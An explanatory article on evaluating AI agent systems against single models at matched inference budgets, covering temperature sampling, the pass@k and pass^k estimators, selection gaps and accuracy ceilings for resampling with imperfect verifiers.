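# Comparing agent systems with single models at equal inference budgets: pass@k, API calls per problem and compute accounting

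## What is compared, and what an inference budget is

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A person can send it a hard problem and take the answer that comes back, or build an agent system, which is a program that makes several dependent calls to the model on the same problem. For instance, the system might ask for a draft, run the draft against tests and then ask for a correction. Agent systems usually score higher on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) than one call to the same model. They also use more computation, which tends to raise scores by itself. Comparisons at equal inference budgets try to separate the effect of the system's design from the effect of the extra computation.

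Inference means running a trained model. An inference budget is how much a system may use on one problem, measured in units such as calls, tokens or dollars. Budgets for agents can be large. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the developers of SWE-Agent, a programming agent, capped each run at $4, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Calls, tokens and temperature

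A call is one request to a language model and the model's response. Programs usually reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), so the term "API call" also appears in papers.

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for the Claude models. Input tokens are the instructions, the problem and any earlier text the program includes. Output tokens, or completion tokens, are everything the model generates. On many current models that includes reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its visible answer. Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

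The model generates its response one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top scores. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

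Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
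| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the model would look up the order in about 64 of 100 calls with the same prompt and escalate the case in about 20. The model reads each chosen token before choosing the next, so one early difference can change everything after it. In an agent, a different token can also lead to a different search query or code edit, and the agent then bases its next step on a different result.

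As the temperature falls towards zero, the choice approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Repeated calls at temperature 0 often still give different outputs, and Anthropic warns its customers of this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the other requests a server processes in the same batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks higher. Kapoor and colleagues built a baseline that relies on this variation. It calls a model at temperature 0 up to five times, stopping when the code passes the tests supplied with the problem.

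Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic says that since October 2026, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. Experimenters who want varied attempts from such a model must rely on the variation its default settings produce.

A model has some probability of solving a given problem on a given call, so a second call can succeed where the first failed. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, depends on this.

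### The methods that recur

The comparison is between a single model and an agent system. A single model is a language model that answers in one call or in several independent calls. An agent system may use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and it is a multi-agent system if it divides its calls among roles or copies that exchange messages.

Papers define agents in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues consider a system more agentic if its environment is more complex, if it needs less supervision, or if the model's own output determines what happens next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) classifies systems by their number of agents, so one agent making fifty calls with tools is still a "single-agent system". A "single-agent baseline" can therefore be far stronger than one call to a model, and it is worth checking which of the two a paper has used.

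The simplest way to spend more calls is repeated sampling, which means asking the same model the same question several times independently. Self-consistency adds a majority vote and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N answers and uses a verifier to choose one. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer, such as unit tests, a trained scorer or the model itself. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tests a version in which the model writes eight answers and then picks the best one in a ninth call.

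Other methods have the model review its own work. In Self-Refine, the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for a fixed number of rounds. In Reflexion, it writes a note after a failed attempt on what went wrong, then tries again using the note. Implementations of Reflexion differ in how they decide that an attempt has failed. On the programming problems that Kapoor and colleagues studied, Reflexion runs the code against tests that come with the problem. The mathematics problems that Mirzaei used have no tests, so the model judges its own answer and retries only if it decides the answer is wrong. These procedures are quite different, because a failed test gives the model information it did not already have.

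Multi-agent debate has several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a fixed number of rounds, often with a majority vote at the end. Mixture-of-agents arranges the calls in layers. Several "proposers" answer independently in the first layer, the proposers in each middle layer combine the previous layer's answers into new ones, and a single aggregator writes the final answer. One model can fill every proposer role, as it did in the experiments Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues report in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They point out that debating agents keep earlier exchanges in memory, so each extra round gives them more to read, while an extra layer in a mixture-of-agents does not lengthen the input to each call.

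A planner with workers divides the problem itself. In the centralised design that *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes, a lead agent writes a plan with one subtask for each worker. Only the workers have tools for acting on the environment. The lead agent reads their findings, sends them short messages between rounds, decides when the evidence is sufficient and writes the final answer. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, gives two reasons to expect it to help. Workers can run at the same time, which should make the system faster. Each worker also has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once), so the lead agent's window does not fill with the details of every search.

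### Why a higher score does not settle the matter

Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems in a benchmark with one call per problem, and an agent system built on the same model solves 70% with ten calls per problem. The extra 30 points could come from the agent's design, such as its planning or self-criticism, or from the additional calls.

But the system with the higher score has both a design that the other lacks and nine more calls. Separating the two effects requires the same model's score with ten independent attempts and some simple way of choosing among them, which nobody in the example has measured. If that score were also 70%, the design would have added nothing. If it were 55%, the design would have added 15 points. If it were 80%, the design would have been a poor use of the calls.

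Repeated attempts alone can raise accuracy substantially. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a code-writing system from DeepMind, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% with no retries to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million (an answer counted if it was among the system's top ten). They call retrying a scientifically meaningless way to raise accuracy, and conclude that evaluations have to control for cost even when the only goal is to find better designs. Mirzaei makes the same argument about Self-Refine, crediting it to earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over seven independent attempts.

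The argument is consistent with agent designs being useful. The 70% system may well be very good, and some multi-agent designs have beaten repeated sampling on equal budgets. But the invented figures don't show whether the system's score comes from a good design or from a larger inference budget.

### The scientific question and the procurement question

How calls should be counted depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the evaluation researchers need from the one a developer needs when choosing a product, and argue that benchmark builders have confused the two.

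The scientific question is which design gets more correct answers from the same amount of computation. Dollars are an awkward unit for this because prices fall over time, which makes results out of date, and a large provider may charge less simply because it is large. Researchers also want both sides to use the same underlying model, since otherwise the comparison measures the models as well as the designs.

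The procurement question is which system a buyer should choose. Price is what matters here, including changes in price. A buyer has little reason to care whether the 70% in the invented example comes from clever design or brute repetition, as long as no other system does as well for less money. The buyer is also free to switch models. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a larger model answering once can use computation more efficiently than a smaller model with an elaborate multi-call method. A buyer may therefore do better with a larger model than with the design that wins the scientific comparison.

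A benchmark that is useful to researchers can mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels, and the model gets all the questions about a novel at once, right after the text. Kapoor and colleagues used it to compare giving the model the entire novel with retrieving only the relevant passages. The two approaches were about equally accurate, and retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure. But users of a real product would mostly ask their questions one at a time, and a model given the entire novel would have to process it again for each question. Under those conditions, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much.

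### What else can differ between the two sides

The most obvious difference between an agent system and a single model is the number of attempts, though some attempts are easy to miss. An agent that writes a program, sees it fail and writes another has made two attempts, even if it submits only the last one.

Attempts also differ in length. Mirzaei capped every call at 1,024 generated tokens for all methods, but calls can still vary in length below that cap. Models that think before answering make length harder to control. On Claude Opus 5.5, thinking is always on and an "effort" setting controls its depth. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default is medium, down from high in the previous version, and the new model tends to think more per turn at the same setting. Two systems that each make ten calls can therefore generate very different numbers of tokens, as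 can the same system before and after a model upgrade.

Access to tests and tools can also differ. If an agent can run its code against example tests and the single model cannot, the comparison measures the value of the tests as well as the design. Kapoor and colleagues dealt with this by letting their retry baselines use the same tests as the agents. The problem is worse when a method can see the correct answers. Mirzaei cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that reported gains from self-correction frequently came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. No method in Mirzaei's own experiments saw the correct answer.

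Finally, developers put different amounts of work into the agent and the baseline. They may spend weeks on the agent's prompts and settings but give the baseline the first prompt they try. The cost of a run doesn't include this work, though the work can change both cost and accuracy. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, Kapoor and colleagues searched automatically for better settings and shorter prompts. They cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. A buyer can spread this one-time cost over every later use, but in research the extra tuning is a confound unless the baseline was tuned the same way.

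Tuning can also amount to writing the answers in by hand. STeP, the leading agent on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena when Kapoor and colleagues examined it, scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline agent from the benchmark's own paper. Its developers had hard-coded policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This suited their aim of combining policies for tasks known in advance, but the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar website. Mirzaei instead fixed every method's settings before the experiment, because choosing the best ones would require the correct answers. As a result, some methods may have run below their best.

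## pass@k: the chance that one of k attempts succeeds

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Most papers now estimate pass@k as Chen, Tworek and colleagues did in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The benefit of extra attempts varies by problem. For three problems printed in the paper, Codex's chances of success on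 one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chances rise to almost 1, 0.84 and 0.05. With 100 attempts, the chance of solving the hardest of the three is still only 0.39.

The natural baseline for an agent that makes ten calls per problem is the single model's pass@10. This comparison favors the single model, because pass@k assumes a perfect selector that finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. An agent that submits a single answer and still beats pass@10 has therefore done something that ten repetitions of the same call could not, but a lower score may be due only to the assumed selector.

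The baseline also needs a suitable temperature. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, so varied attempts help. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A researcher who tunes the single model for one attempt and then samples it 100 times at the same temperature will understate its pass@100.

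### Estimating pass@k from samples

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. If they make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, the score can vary a good deal between runs because each problem contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem, with n larger than k (200 attempts for values of k up to 100), and counted the correct attempts, c. They then calculated the probability that k attempts chosen at random from those n would include at least one success.

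There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. A group without any success must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Say a model makes ten attempts at a problem, three are correct, and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

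The estimator gives the chance that five attempts drawn from the pool of ten, without replacement, include a success. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the original formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. This is lower because it amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can come up twice. Without replacement, each failure drawn leaves fewer failures in the pool, which makes a group of five more likely to include a success.

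The shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, and the shortcut is exactly right when three of ten attempts succeed. But a researcher who makes ten attempts will often see one success or five instead. With one success the shortcut gives 0.41, and with five it gives 0.97, so the unlucky sample lowers the estimate by much more than the lucky one raises it. Averaged over all the samples that could occur, the shortcut gives 0.760 and the estimator gives 0.832. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that it can be wrong on a given sample but has no tendency to be wrong in one direction.

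The bias shrinks as n grows, so a team that samples its model more often gets a higher score from the shortcut even if the model is no better. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

Computing the estimator directly involves enormous numbers. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. The usual code avoids them by rewriting the fraction as a product with one factor for each success:

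$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example, the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, and their product is 0.083, the same as 21/252. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product can't overflow. If there are fewer than k failures, every group of k attempts must contain a success, and the code returns 1.

### Why pass@1 cannot supply the baseline

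In the invented example from the opening section, a model scored 40% with one call per problem and an agent scored 70% with ten. It may look as though the formula can now supply the missing baseline. It can't, because 40% is an average over problems, and pass@10 depends on how the successes are spread. Here are three models with the same pass@1:

| Chance of solving a problem on one attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 |
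|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every problem | 0.40 | 0.994 |
| 0.57 on 70% of the problems, 0 on the rest | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 on 40% of the problems, 0 on the rest | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the model has a 0.4 chance of solving each problem, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed on about 99.4% of problems, and the agent's 70% is well below what a perfect selector could get from those attempts. If the model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the others, repeated attempts gain nothing, and the agent has solved problems that the model could not solve alone in any number of calls. Any other spread of difficulty with the same pass@1 gives a pass@10 between 0.40 and 0.994, so the only way to get the matched baseline is to run the model repeatedly on each problem.

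Putting average accuracy into the formula always gives the highest of these answers. The three Codex problems above have an average accuracy of 0.36, which gives a pass@10 of 0.99 in the formula. The correct pass@10 is the average of the three problems' separate values, 0.63.

Real models with similar accuracy can differ almost this much. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The models worked with tools and a simulated customer, and an attempt succeeded only if it left the company's database in exactly the right state. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Two of them had nearly the same pass@1:

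| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks never solved in 20 attempts | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra was close to the all-or-nothing case, with mixed results on only 129 tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A more elaborate system that solved 85% of the tasks with the same inference budget as 20 attempts would beat repeated sampling by 14 percentage points if it ran on GPT-6 Astra, but lose by 9 if it ran on Kimi-K3.

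The ranking of two models can also reverse as k grows. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) compared a DeepSeek coding model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version did far better with one attempt, but the original version overtook it when both had many attempts. They found the same pattern for many models, though not all, and attributed it to the instruction-trained models giving less varied answers.

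For large k, a benchmark's pass@k depends almost entirely on its hardest problems. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, so a problem with p = 0.5 has a pass@10 of 0.999. A benchmark usually improves more slowly. If its problems have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass@1 is also 0.5, but pass@k is 1 − 1/(k + 1), which is only 0.909 for ten attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general rule that if the density of very hard problems follows a power law near p = 0, the shortfall 1 − pass@k also shrinks as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that power-law scaling of the benchmark average requires this kind of power law among the hard problems. A smoothly rising benchmark score can therefore come from combining problems of different difficulty, even if the model doesn't improve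 steadily on any particular one.

### Samples, submissions and attempts inside an agent

Pass@k lets the model submit all k attempts, but contestants in programming contests lose points for wrong submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) therefore uses a metric called n@k, in which the system generates k programs for a problem, submits n of them, and solves the problem if any of the n passes the hidden tests. To choose the n, the system may use only information a human contestant would have, such as the example tests in the problem statement.

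AlphaCode's main results are 10@k scores, the share of problems solved when a system generates k samples and submits at most 10 of them. Its best model solved 34.2% of the problems in a held-out set by this measure. A 10@k score should be reported with its k. Without the limit on submissions, a system could use the hidden tests to sort its good programs from its bad ones. Pass@k is the special case k@k, where every sample can be submitted, so it is an upper bound on n@k for the same k samples.

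This notation is useful for agents, whose developers often report a "pass@1" where the 1 means one complete run, which can contain many model calls. In the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged between 11 and 15 model calls per attempt, depending on the type of business. Many of those calls were steps towards a single result, such as looking up a customer's record. But if a coding agent writes and tests eight programs and submits the last one, its score is closer to 1@8 than to the pass@1 of a model that answered once. For an agent that makes 12 calls per run, pass@5 uses 60 calls, so the single-model baseline with the same number of calls is pass@60.

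PlanSearch, which Wang, Cassano and colleagues introduced, asks the model for observations about a problem, combines them into different plans and turns each plan into a program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached a pass@200 of 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling. This is good evidence that varied plans help. But k is the number of finished programs, and PlanSearch makes additional calls to produce the observations and plans. With the same total number of calls, repeated sampling could have made more than 200 attempts.

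### pass^k and reliability

For many uses, one success in k is the wrong thing to measure. A company can't process a customer's refund 20 times and keep the best result. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for these cases. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which for one problem is p^k. Its estimator follows the same logic as before, but counts the groups made up entirely of successes:

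$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. In the table of invented models, the model that solves every problem with probability 0.4 has the best pass@10, at 0.994, and the worst pass^10, at 0.0001. The all-or-nothing model scores 0.40 on both.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also rank in opposite orders on pass@20 and pass^20. Kimi-K3 led by 23 points on pass@20, but on pass^20 GPT-6 Astra scored 46.9% and Kimi-K3 17.6%. Both pass^20 figures are slightly too high because Li, Ko and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power instead of using the unbiased estimator. They did this because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so barely separates weak models. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share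 of tasks solved every time, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3, so GPT-6 Astra still leads.

If an agent design raised a model's success rate on some problems from 50% to 100%, pass@1 and pass^k on those problems would rise greatly, but pass@k would hardly change for large k. Judging the design by pass@k alone would therefore miss an improvement that customers would notice.

Models can be unreliable even when their accuracy is close to perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on the measure that allows four chances within a family, but they averaged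 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related versions. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 8 to 80 points. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on easy questions in general.

A pass^k score also needs its k stated, since succeeding in all of three runs is much easier than succeeding in all of 20. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs each task three times and reports the share of tasks passed at least once and the share passed every time. Tasks receive graded scores, so the developers also had to choose a threshold for passing. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 noticeably changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two rankings (1 would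 mean no change).

### Misuse of the formula

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and agents easily break this assumption. Wang, Cassano and colleagues took 75 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only sometimes. They had it write five plans for each problem and 25 programs from each plan. Programs from the same plan tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so 25 programs from one plan amount to far fewer than 25 independent attempts.

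The error can be large. Suppose one of the five plans always leads to a correct program and the other four never do. The pool then holds 125 programs, 25 of them correct, and the estimator gives a pass@25 of 0.998. But an agent that picks one plan at random and writes 25 programs from it will succeed only one time in five.

Feedback breaks the assumption in a different way. In Reflexion, each attempt uses notes on earlier failures, so the fifth attempt does not have the same chance of success as the first. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such methods from its analysis for this reason, along with code repair guided by test results. The attempts inside one run can't be used as the n in the formula, but researchers can still estimate an agent's pass@k by restarting the whole agent n times and treating each complete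 run as one attempt, provided nothing carries over between runs. In the business tasks, the test software restored the database before every attempt, because a refund left over from one run could change the result of the next.

Another mistake is to make too few attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k attempts. The expected value of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Hugging Face's *code eval*, a widely available implementation, reports pass@k only when every problem has at least k attempts.

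The estimate is still unreliable when there are barely enough attempts to compute it. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. The paper interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero. *QuestA* (2025), which used pass@k to study mathematical reasoning, made at least 2k attempts per problem to steady its estimates.

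When running k attempts per problem is impractical, researchers extrapolate pass@k from fewer attempts. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points all come from the same samples, that some are much less precise than others, and that the trend for small k may not continue. They instead estimate how difficulty varies across problems, assuming that it follows a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and calculate pass@k from that. They also use more of their samples on the hardest problems, which matter most for large k. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also pool information across problems in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. With both methods, estimates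 for large k depend on an assumed distribution of difficulty among the very hard problems, where there are the fewest successes to check it against.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that mistakenly count test cases as attempts, setting n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that passed. Under this method, a program that passes four of ten tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1, even though both programs are wrong. The second gets 1 because it failed only three tests, so any group of five must include one that it passed. The tests all examine the same program, so passing one of them is not a successful attempt at the problem.

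Jiang and colleagues used three simulated agents in their own evaluation software to compare pass@5 computed from individual tests with pass@5 computed from complete runs. The agents scored between 0.96 and 0.98 when tests were counted, and between 0 and 0.13 when complete runs were counted. The simulation shows how large the error can get, but not how many published scores contain it. In a small trial, a real coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one of five tasks. The paper calls its corrected metric "reliability@k", an unfortunate name because the formula is still that of pass@k. An agent that succeeds in four of eight runs gets a reliability@5 of 1.

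## Choosing one answer from many attempts

Pass@k measures accuracy with a perfect selector, but a deployed system has to return one answer and may choose a wrong one. The selection gap is pass@k minus the accuracy of the answers the system chooses. If a model's pass@10 is 80% and a majority vote over the same ten attempts is right 55% of the time, the vote's selection gap is 25 points. An agent that scores 70% with ten calls would beat the vote but not pass@10, so whether it looks better than repeated sampling depends on which of the two the researcher compares it with.

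Majority voting can score far below pass@k. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that the pass@k of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems rose to 98% with enough attempts, while the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, extra attempts only make the vote more likely to select that answer.

In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) measured the gap on a newer model with a more realistic budget. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and Hu applied several selection methods to the same five. The counts below cover 2,888 sets of programs, from three runs on about 960 problems.

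| How the system chooses | Accuracy | Selection gap (points) | Wrong first programs replaced by right ones | Right first programs replaced by wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first program | 72.3% | 11.7 | – | – |
| Asks a smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 9.8 | 175 | 118 |
| Runs tests that the model wrote | 75.0% | 9.0 | 80 | 2 |
| Asks a model from the same family | 75.8% | 8.2 | 199 | 98 |
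| Runs the problem's public tests | 80.5% | 3.6 | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect choice (pass@5) | 84.1% | 0 | 339 | 0 |

When a model chose the answer, many problems went from wrong to right, but about half as many or more went from right to wrong. Choosing with the model's own tests made almost no right answers wrong, partly because the tests seldom had any effect. At least one program passed them in only 36% of cases, and otherwise the system kept the first program. The results of these tests matched the official grade on just 53% of programs, compared with 93% for the public tests.

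A method that only chooses among the five original programs cannot score higher than pass@5, but an agent that rewrites a program after a failed test can, because its final program may not be one of those five.

Sometimes the attempts are too similar for choosing among them to help much. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Hu found that all five attempts gave the same answer 88% of the time. Pass@5 was only 3 points above the accuracy of the first attempt, and majority voting and having a model choose the answer both scored slightly below the first attempt.

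### When pass@k is a fair baseline

Pass@k is a fair baseline when both the agent system and the single model have a reliable checker. In formal mathematics, for example, a program can verify every step of a proof. A system can keep sampling until a proof passes, so its accuracy equals its pass@k. The checker must not accept wrong answers, but it can reject some correct ones, since more samples can usually make up for them.

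*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly accuracy falls as a verifier becomes less reliable. A small model gave 32 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a verifier chose one. With a perfect verifier, accuracy was 77.2%, the same as pass@32. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from a majority vote without a verifier. Only about 21% of single attempts were correct, so even a small error rate let through many wrong answers.

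Without a checker to identify correct answers, pass@k overstates how well repeated sampling works. In the extreme case, blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a pass@10 of 94%. Honovich and Levy (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, found a milder version of this on MATH and a set of factual questions, where listing likely answers covered at least as many correct ones as repeatedly sampling the model, with far fewer samples. A high pass@k on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out the answers.

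Pass@k also counts correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning, which can widen the apparent selection gap between pass@k and best-of-N. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind answers to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Pass@k was far ahead of best-of-N when a program compared only the final answers, but the lead shrank when the checkers also required sound reasoning.

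### The ceiling on resampling

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these errors cap accuracy, however large the budget.

Suppose a system samples answers until the verifier accepts one, and then returns it. Each attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability f. For now, assume the verifier accepts every correct answer. The remaining probability, 1 − p − f, is the chance that the verifier rejects the attempt and the system tries again. The system returns a correct answer if the first attempt is correct, or if it rejects the first and the second is correct, and so on:

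$$p + (1-p-f)\,p + (1-p-f)^2\,p + \dots = \frac{p}{p+f}$$

If p is 0.3 and f is 0.1, the accuracy is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, however many attempts the system may make. With a limit of k attempts, it is

$$\frac{p}{p+f}\left[1-(1-p-f)^k\right]$$

| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Accuracy of the returned answer | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 3 |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 14 |
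| 10 | 97% | 75% | 23 |
| 100 | 100% | 75% | 25 |

Iyengar gives a more general formula for verifiers that also reject some correct answers. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling would fall to 0.15/0.25, or 60%. Collecting all k attempts and choosing at random among the accepted ones gives the same accuracy as taking the first accepted one.

The ceiling is lowest on hard problems. If p is 0.01 and f is still 0.1, the ceiling is 9%. Hard problems keep pass@k rising when k is large, so much of that rise is unattainable for a system with an imperfect verifier.

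Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B and the HumanEval programming problems. They assume that 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The system doesn't know which problems are hard, but the hard ones fail more often and so make up more of what is left after each round:

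| Attempt, if the tests rejected all earlier ones | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2nd | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3rd | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even if the attempts are free. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, the answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

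In their main experiments, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, as the verifier. They judged correctness with the much larger test sets HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger sets. For many weaker models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap.

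The researchers also calculated the best number of attempts on HumanEval when wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama models. If the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. When the harm was smaller, the best number varied a lot between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so better tests would make more attempts worthwhile.

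Iyengar revisited these results in October 2026 and found what appears to be the opposite pattern. In a study of 17 models on HumanEval+, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes few of them. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct.

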